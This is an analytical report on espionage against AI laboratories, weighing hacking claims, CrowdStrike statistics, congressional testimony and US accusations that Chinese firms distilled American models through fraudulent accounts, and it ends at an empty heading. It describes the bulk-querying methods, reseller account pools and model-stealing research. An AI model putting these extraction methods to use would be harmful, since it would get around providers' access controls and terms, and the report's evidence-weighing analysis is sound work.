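Only a few attempts to break into leading AI laboratories are publicly known, and the most discussed dates from early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

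Algorithmic secrets that can be stated in a sentence are likely to appear on a staff forum. Nobody outside the company has published which messages the hacker took, or tested the executives' belief about who was responsible. The breach therefore doesn't support any claim about China or any other state.

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of being based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed OpenAI employees attachments containing malware. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate mailboxes. Earlier that year, the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign that used the same malware against fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have connections to one leading American AI organisation. Whoever was behind that campaign probably wanted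 the organisation's information, but there is no public sign that they got any.

Hackers can also get laboratories' data from suppliers. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes from the data company Mercor. Such a breach may expose the training material of several laboratories at once, though it does not necessarily reveal how any of them trains its models.

### The 58 percent figure

In June 2026 CrowdStrike announced that China-linked groups had made more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026. TechInformed gives the full breakdown, which excludes FAMOUS CHOLLIMA because its intrusions were so numerous that they would have skewed the data.

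That exclusion makes a great difference because FAMOUS CHOLLIMA alone accounted for 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions against the sector, meaning those in which a person types commands on the victim's system. The last column below applies the published shares to the remaining 53 percent. The results are approximate because "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions may not be exactly the same set.

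| Country linked to the group | Published share | Number, if the total was 41 | Rough share with FAMOUS CHOLLIMA included |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 24 | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 9 | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 6 | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 2 | 3% |

If the false job applicants are counted, North Korea replaces China as the leading source of state-sponsored intrusions. There is a reasonable case for excluding them from a discussion of espionage, since they mostly want wages. But readers who see only "58 percent of state-sponsored intrusions" cannot know that the figure excludes the most active state-sponsored group.

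The percentages also come without a total. The smallest total that produces all four percentages is 41 intrusions, divided as in the table. Larger totals such as 82 also fit, and the real one may be far higher. If the total was 41, counting one intrusion under Iran instead of China would lower China's share to 56 percent.

CrowdStrike defines the technology sector as hardware, software, semiconductors, and IT services and consulting, so a consultancy that runs other companies' email counts the same as an AI developer. The company did not identify any of the targets, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). North American organisations accounted for 45 percent of the interactive intrusions CrowdStrike observed against the sector. That share may partly reflect where its customers are, because a security company sees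 most on its own customers' networks.

Attribution also depends on judgement. Analysts usually group intrusions by shared tools, servers and habits, then link each group to a country. CrowdStrike writes that its 58 percent rests on "observed targeting patterns". If a group's choice of victims helped to identify it as Chinese, citing those victims as evidence of what China wants is partly circular.

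Linking an intrusion to China also does not show that the Chinese government ordered it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has named three Chinese companies that provide cyber services to the country's intelligence agencies, as part of a wider commercial market. A contractor in that market may break in because an agency asked it to, which would make the intrusion state-directed. It may also break in hoping to find a buyer afterwards, and the intrusion might then be state-supported if an agency later paid for the files.

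Some of the intrusions clearly had purposes other than stealing AI methods. SUNRISE PANDA targeted technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, especially mail systems that might give access to government communications. MURKY PANDA tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, mostly American, in several sectors. WARP PANDA repeatedly exploited weaknesses in North American technology companies' systems and kept its access. CrowdStrike says such groups also use technology suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. It also recorded growth in Chinese hacking well beyond AI, with China-linked activity up 38 percent across all sectors and targeting of logistics up 85 percent.

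CrowdStrike's blog describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" for China, but its press release is headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The Washington Times (2026) followed the press release and reported that the five PANDA groups were stealing valuable AI technology, although neither the blog nor the press release describes any stolen model, dataset or recipe.

Even a complete and correctly attributed count of intrusions would not measure how much know-how was stolen. One group could break into 24 mail servers and learn nothing about AI, while another could steal a laboratory's notes on reinforcement learning in a single intrusion. China's share of the count would also fall if Iranian hackers became more active, even if Chinese hackers stole as much as before.

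### Testimony to Congress

The US House Intelligence Committee heard several such warnings on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that a Chinese intelligence officer today would be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said that the campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, emphasised that private companies had become counterintelligence targets.

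Their argument is plausible because frontier laboratories hold knowledge that could save a competitor time and money, and companies have fewer means of detecting spies than government agencies do. But Cilluffo inferred from the value of the target what China's intelligence service must want, and Defense One reports no new case of theft from a laboratory. The witnesses had also left government, so they may not have known the latest intelligence, and could not have discussed it in public if they had. The White House has directed national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but it has not set up a counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

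David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, went further before the same committee. His testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a model stolen from an American laboratory. He told members that "pieces" of each part of the scenario had already happened. His evidence on laboratories consisted of the Ding case and the American accusations of distillation. He cited the jury's espionage verdict, which the judge overturned on 20 August.

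A less one-sided hearing took place in June before the House committee on China. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported testimony that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, as well as warnings against broad anti-China measures. *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) lists a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the head of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, among the witnesses. The failures of the China Initiative lend some support to the warnings against broad measures.

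### Other collectors and Chinese precautions

Russia and Iran also hack technology companies to gather intelligence, and sometimes to destroy data. Russia's 4.9 percent share of CrowdStrike's count might represent only two intrusions, so it is weak evidence of how much Russian agencies take. Hackers who breach an AI company are also not always looking for AI secrets. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers it attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the email accounts of some of its senior leaders, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft later found that they had also accessed some of its source code.

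Allied governments have also engaged in economic espionage. Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary and CIA director, said in 2014 that France was the most capable thief of American technology after China. There seems to be no comparable public accusation that an American ally has stolen AI training methods. Allies may not collect them, or Washington may prefer to complain to allies in private.

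American agencies have broken into Chinese technology companies. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had penetrated the telecoms manufacturer Huawei's network and copied product source code. The agency wanted to investigate Huawei's ties to the Chinese military and to spy on foreign customers that used its equipment. American policy forbids collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but outsiders cannot easily verify that the agencies comply. Even if they do, they have good reason to assess Chinese AI developers' progress, and could collect training methods for that purpose without giving them to a company.

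The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about Chinese progress, or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. That month, The Information also reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

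Chinese precautions suggest what officials in Beijing fear and what they think their developers have to protect. Security measures in either country do not establish that American agencies recruited anyone or that China stole from an American laboratory. Travel limits also help China keep researchers whom foreign companies might hire, so fear of espionage may be only part of the reason for them. The MSS also makes accusations of its own. In January 2024 it said that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had recruited a foreign consultant to spy on China, as RUSI's *‘Countries are now forced to confront it’* mentions. The case had no known connection with AI.

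### Secret evidence and commercial interest

An intelligence agency may have an intercepted order, a bank record or a source inside a ministry. Any of these could establish whether a state directed an acquisition, but server logs and stolen files seldom can. This is a good reason to take MI5's judgement about CGTRI more seriously than a newspaper's guess. MI5 also made a specific claim about a named organisation, and universities can check that claim against their own grant records. A general warning that China wants AI technology is much harder to disprove. As early as 2022, in a joint address with the FBI, MI5 told businesses that know-how in advanced technology, including AI, was likely to interest the Chinese Communist Party.

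The public still has to trust the agency about the decisive facts. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint congressional report on Chinese AI models that ends with a classified annex, so most readers can examine only part of the case. Agreement among the Five Eyes agencies adds less than it may appear to, because they share intelligence and a joint warning might rest on one source. Secret intelligence also does not always settle a question. The Korea Daily cites CNN's reporting that American agencies were divided over whether a Chinese woman connected with Jensen Huang, of the chipmaker Nvidia, was an intelligence operative. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

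Agencies also have their own interests, and former officials who describe a neglected threat often ask for more money to address it, as several did in July. The Chinese embassies have an obvious interest in denying the accusations, and their published replies contain no more evidence than the accusations do. They would probably call an MI5 accusation "fabricated" whether or not it was true.

Security companies see more of what happens on a network than of who gives the orders. They can recover malware, reconstruct how a hacker moved between machines, and sometimes list the stolen files. Other specialists can check these findings if the company publishes the technical details. The companies' commercial interests mainly affect which findings they promote and how strongly they word them, as the difference between CrowdStrike's blog and its press release shows.

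*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what AI security needs most, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists. It puts a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first and better sharing of threat information second. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND, where other authors work, asked independent reviewers to look for signs that this commercial interest had influenced the paper.

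The same paper concludes that AI laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone, and asks governments to share classified intelligence with the laboratories. A laboratory could then check an agency's suspicions against its own access logs, and the agency could learn which were wrong. Outsiders would probably see neither the intelligence nor the results of these checks.

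## Distillation: access records, the US advisory and experiments

The most detailed public accusations against Chinese AI developers are based on access logs. Between February and September 2026, American companies and agencies accused a growing list of Chinese firms of sending millions of queries to American models and training their own models on the answers. The logs are good evidence that somebody collected answers in bulk and fairly good evidence of which companies did so, though outsiders have not seen the records. They provide almost no evidence about the Chinese government's role. Experiments suggest that training on a model's answers can transfer much of its skill at particular tasks, but far less of the knowledge its developer used to build it.

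### From queries to a trained model

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described a way to pass a large model's knowledge to a smaller one. A large image-recognition model, the "teacher", might put the chance that a photograph shows a dog at 90 percent, a wolf at 9 percent and a bus at almost zero. The smaller "student" learned to reproduce all these probabilities, so it also picked up that dogs look more like wolves than like buses.

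Customers of a commercial language model usually see only the text it produces, so a rival has less to work with. It collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards poor answers, such as code that fails to run, and trains its own model to predict the rest one token at a time. For a prompt x and a saved answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this sum:

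L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token assigned a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the sum, and one assigned 90 percent adds only 0.1. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did, including on similar prompts that were not in its training data.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the intermediate steps. Several providers therefore restrict access to their models' full reasoning. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, another company's model may score each of the student's attempts, so the student can learn from the teacher's scores without copying its text.

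Distillation is common. Toner notes that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. Providers object when the distilled model will compete with their own.

### The accusations from February to June

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to hide its activity. Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the same committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, summarises other parts of the memo. OpenAI had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from several major Chinese developers and some university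 laboratories, and had traced some activity to Russia. It reported that the operators now used its models to filter data and simulate human feedback, as well as to produce answers. Mahmood's summary gives no count of OpenAI's queries or accounts.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

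| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

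Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies allegedly bought it from resellers that spread requests over large pools of accounts, and one reseller mixed their queries with those of unrelated customers. That mixing is a reason to be cautious about attribution, since an account in the pool might belong to an unrelated customer. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

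Anthropic's links to individual employees are more specific than most public attributions of hacking. But it published neither the logs nor the names, so readers cannot check those links. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

Product testing could explain some of the traffic more easily than the rest. Developers test their competitors' products, and 150,000 exchanges might not be many for a large evaluation. It is harder to explain why an evaluation would have Claude grade answers against a rubric or write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A tester might also switch, but 13 million exchanges concentrated on coding and tool use look much more like an effort to produce training data.

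Anthropic believes DeepSeek used the rewording of sensitive replies to train models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Chinese chatbots must follow censorship rules whoever owns them, so this shows a company preparing a product for its home market, but it does not show that an official ordered the queries.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies. According to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), he alleged that foreign entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques for bypassing safeguards. He conceded that distilled models did not fully match the originals, but said that they let foreign developers release comparable products at much lower cost. He also called the foundations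 of such models "fragile", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

News reports attributed a larger role to the Chinese state than the memorandum did. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) describes the accused as foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios called them "China-backed actors", and the headline of ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* named the country itself. The difference matters because it is much easier to establish where a company is based than whether a government backs it. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and telling its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

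Anthropic's next accusation concerned Alibaba, a much larger company. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported the letter for Reuters but did not say how Anthropic had identified the operators.

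In September Anthropic raised its total, attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts (Jayaprakash, 2026). This period overlaps the earlier one by five weeks, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also said that it had disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories in eight months. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on the replies. If so, some of the queries both served a customer and produced training data, and some of the customers' sensitive information went to an American company.

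### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the allegations company by company:

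| Company | American models it allegedly queried | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training V3 and R1, including reasoning, legal work and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | The M2 model |
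| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and tool use in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Some of this repeats what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours. The agencies may have relied on Anthropic's data, so their agreement with the company is weaker confirmation than it looks. But the entries on OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models suggest that the agencies also used other sources. Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives the Moonshot allegation some support, since it mentions one distillation case involving the company's Fable or Mythos class of models.

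The entry on DeepSeek lists models that the company allegedly queried to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released the following month. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are on the list but came out later, so they cannot have contributed to the original V3 or R1. They might have contributed to the updated versions that DeepSeek released during 2025. Several GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have contributed to the originals.

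The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure isn't the model's full cost, since DeepSeek itself reported that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. But distilled data may not have cost DeepSeek much. At an assumed five cents each, a million exchanges would cost $50,000, or about 1 percent of $5.6 million. The omitted cost is large only if it includes what the American companies spent developing the teacher model.

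The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Access logs cannot establish this, because they record how much data a company collected but not how much it kept after filtering, what share of the training data it made up, or how good the model would have been without it. Answering those questions would require the companies' internal records or an experiment that trained the same model with and without the distilled data.

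### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the four degrees of state involvement, this phrase supports at most the label "state-tolerated", and only tentatively, given the word "likely". SecureWorld points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* likewise describes the advisory as detailed about technique but cautious about the state's role.

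US standards for intelligence analysis define "likely" as a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. If the three agencies used the word that way, they saw a substantial chance that the government did not know.

The phrase also leaves open what officials knew and when. Anyone in Beijing who followed AI knew about Anthropic's accusations once the company published them in February 2026. Knowledge in late 2024, when the alleged campaigns began, would be much more significant, because officials would have needed a private source, perhaps the companies themselves. The public wording is consistent with the agencies withholding an intercepted message that shows this earlier knowledge, but also with their having inferred it from how closely the Chinese government watches its technology companies.

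CyberScoop's article describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Chinese leaders. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it goes further than the quoted text. Encouraging an act, even tacitly, is more than knowing about it. If the government had promised money or protection, the case would be close to "state-supported", but neither appears in the published quotations.

General state funding of a company would not show that the state directed its distillation. Z.AI, for example, has raised money from city-backed funds, but investors do not commission everything a company's engineers do. According to SecureWorld, the agencies' advisory describes the resellers' services as a way around both Chinese and American access controls, which complicates the idea of official approval. Chinese companies that used these services may have been breaking their own country's rules, which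 officials may have chosen not to enforce.

### The Chinese replies

American officials threatened sanctions and accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3, the model it released on 16 July. China's Ministry of Commerce then gave the most substantial official reply, before the advisory was issued. CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown University, translated the full statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

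The Commerce Ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. It argued that Chinese models follow very soon after American ones and that some already lead the world, and it accused Washington of ignoring this. It credited the companies' progress to years of basic research, self-reliance and open cooperation. It also accused many American AI companies of distilling Chinese models for their research and training.

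The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and large multinationals that had called distillation a common technique. The spokesperson said China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests but wanted more dialogue on AI, in line with what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

CSET notes that the statement rejects the charge of distillation while arguing that both countries practise it widely. These positions are compatible, but the second weakens the first, because a company that had not distilled would have little need to show that the practice was normal. A quick release is also much weaker evidence against distillation than the ministry implied. A developer can add distilled answers late in training, after it has built most of the model, and fine-tuning on them can take hours.

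Its claim about American companies has some basis, although it named none. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was distilling several outside models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to train a new model. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor said so only after outsiders had noticed. Cursor reused published weights rather than distilling a model, but the case does show American dependence on Chinese work.

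DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows others to distil it, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid the use of their outputs to train competing models. An American company can therefore distil R1 without breaking its terms. It is less clear whether breaking the American companies' terms amounts to theft. A Chinese specialist told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that American companies had turned to lobbying instead of the courts because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). The Fudan commentary adds that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it is not evidence of who opened the accounts.

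American industry is divided as well. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. These signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers and Meta distils models itself. They did not dispute that the alleged campaigns had taken place.

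After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

### What a student learns from answers

Early experiments suggested that distillation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned to sound confident and well organised without learning more facts. On a set of factual questions drawn from Google searches, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored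 31.

The same researchers also tried a narrow approach, training on some 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated to resemble the test. This raised the score from 20 to 27. So even in 2023, a rival could close much of the gap on a task it chose in advance. The alleged Chinese campaigns were also narrow, with huge numbers of queries on coding, tool use and reasoning.

Reasoning models made distillation much more effective. According to its R1 report of January 2025, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and trained smaller models on them. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained this way without any reinforcement learning of its own, scored 72.6 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 79.8 for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to the same starting model, the model scored only 47.

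DeepSeek owned the teacher, had its complete reasoning and could filter the samples. Outsiders with less data have also done well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 questions, had a Google model write out its reasoning on them and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50, and to 56.7 when they made it reason for longer before answering. Training on a random 1,000 of the questions instead gave a score of 36.7, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3.

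These results change how the access logs should be interpreted. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the total Anthropic reported in February, but 150 times as many as the s1 team needed. Alibaba might have learned less per exchange from its 151 million, especially if many were repetitive. The s1 team's choice of questions mattered nearly as much as their number, and the student model's developer has to supply the skill to choose them.

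The student model seems to learn largely a way of working from its teacher. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long reasoning traces and raised its AIME score by 40 points to 56.7. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. The student apparently learned when to check a result, go back and try another approach, even from failed attempts.

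| Training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47 |
| ByteDance's improved reinforcement learning | 50 |
| 1,000 traces from a Google model | 50 |
| The same, with longer thinking | 57 |
| 17,000 reasoning traces | 57 |
| 800,000 samples from R1 | 73 |

The comparison is approximate, because two of the teams started from a version of the model that could already follow instructions, and the teams did not all average over the same number of attempts. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points. Even so, training on R1's samples produced a far higher score than either reinforcement-learning recipe. The comparison with DeepSeek's own recipe, 73 against 47, is the most reliable, because DeepSeek ran both tests and started from the same model.

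One experiment suggests that traces can give a student new ways of solving problems, rather than merely bring out abilities it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the originals caught up or overtook them when both had hundreds. The distilled model kept its lead over its original.

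The student model must still be capable enough to benefit. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently gain from long reasoning traces and often learned more from shorter, simpler ones. Limited capability may also help explain the poor results of 2023. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 2023 study was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, compared with about 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Absorptive capacity matters for models as well as for engineers, and a Chinese company with a strong base model of its own gets more from Claude's answers than a company with a weaker one would.

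All of these experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3 or the current Qwen, and most tested mathematics problems with checkable answers. The alleged campaigns of 2026 targeted long coding tasks and the use of software tools, where the student model must respond to unexpected results. Laboratories have also become more careful about showing their models' reasoning. A plausible explanation that Claude writes after the fact may leave out the false starts and corrections that made the reasoning traces of 2025 so useful. The gains in the DeepSeek and s1 experiments therefore do not by themselves show how much the accused companies gained.

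### Which know-how the answers reveal

A model's outputs reveal more about its training data than about any other part of the know-how behind it. A laboratory may spend heavily on expert-written examples of good legal analysis or well-planned code, and its model's answers resemble them. A rival that collects enough answers can rebuild something like the original dataset, which is why Toner considers training data the main area where distillation matters. The rival can also learn part of what the laboratory considers a good answer by having the model grade other answers. It still does not learn which documents the laboratory rejected, in what proportions the laboratory mixed the rest, or which of the laboratory's purchases were worthless.

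Ordinary queries can reveal a little of a model's architecture. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. This revealed the models' internal widths, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, which OpenAI had not published. The method did not show how the earlier layers were arranged, and it relied on details of the models' probabilities that providers have since restricted.

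A model's answers reveal almost nothing about its training recipe. ByteDance's setting of 0.28 for the upper clip helped to produce a better model, but the number doesn't appear in that model's solution to a geometry problem. Answers also don't reveal the extra numerical precision in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the software that keeps thousands of chips busy, or an engineer's sense of what to try when a training run fails.

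Distillation can nevertheless reduce the need for such knowledge. DeepSeek's experiment shows that a company that trains on a teacher's traces gets some of the benefit of reinforcement learning without mastering the method. It can then start its own reinforcement learning from a better position. But when the teacher improves, the company has to collect new answers. DeepSeek similarly concluded in its report that progress beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

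The Fudan commentary makes this argument on behalf of Chinese developers. It lists advances that a company could not have copied from a chatbot's replies, including DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. DeepSeek published that design, and anyone can inspect it in the released models. The commentary is less convincing when it also lists the "mixture of experts" architecture, which Google researchers had used in language models years before DeepSeek improved it.

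### Mahmood and Toner on the importance of distillation

Two witnesses gave Congress opposing interpretations of much the same evidence within a week in April. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump. He argued that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to compete directly, so its companies increasingly rely on an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to obtain American technology. He described Chinese AI development as largely based on distillation. Toner told senators that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much, and that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative.

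Mahmood's main argument for the importance of distillation is that the best Chinese models steadily trail the best American ones by a few months. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular lag, while copying naturally would. The regularity needs explaining, but distillation is only one possible explanation. A developer would also trail at a fairly constant distance if it read American papers, hired people with American experience, or waited to see which ideas work before using its scarce chips on them. The Commerce Ministry drew the opposite conclusion from a short interval, and its inference is no more reliable.

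He also mentions that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate distillation would explain this, but so would the large amount of ChatGPT text on the public internet, which any developer's web scraper collects. The behaviour proves that ChatGPT's words were in the training data, but not that DeepSeek queried OpenAI to get them. Mahmood estimates that DeepSeek's early efforts probably used a few accounts and produced a few thousand samples, and he concedes that it is hard to know how much distillation has accelerated Chinese AI.

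The claim of state backing has less support. In his account of distillation, Mahmood describes companies opening accounts and training models, but cites no order, payment or promise from an official. His evidence of state involvement comes from other cases, mainly that of Linwei Ding. He told the committee that Ding's thefts were prompted by an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers and were meant to benefit China's national AI programme. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage after Mahmood's April testimony, so Mahmood's best example of state-backed theft from an AI laboratory no longer holds.

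He also cites the Chinese law that obliges citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. A company that received a demand for help from the state under this law might not be able to refuse or talk about it, so a company's silence doesn't prove that it acted independently. But the law isn't evidence that the state made such a demand.

Toner's position fits the experiments better. She argues that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work but cannot replace the rest of the training process, and that the size of the boost cannot be determined from public information. The 2025 results support her view of what distillation can and cannot do, because they show a large gain on specific tasks in students that were already strong. Her judgement that distillation is unlikely to be the main factor is less secure, because she gives no measurement either, and she testified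 before Anthropic reported the far larger volumes it attributed to Alibaba.

One practical test would be whether the accused companies' progress slows when they lose access. Their models should fall behind soonest in the skills the companies allegedly collected most, such as tool use and coding, and hold up better in areas where the companies relied on their own research. The effect of losing access would be difficult to isolate, because resellers quickly replace banned accounts and American chip controls change at the same time.

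## How far apart American and Chinese developers are

On public and private tests in 2026, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by two to ten months. Politicians and commentators often quote this gap as a single number, and some treat its small size as a sign of copying. The number depends heavily on which models and tests an analyst compares. A lag of a given length also means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2025, because AI is improving faster. Nobody appears to have worked out how much of the gap comes from compute, methods, data or copying.

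### How to count a gap in months

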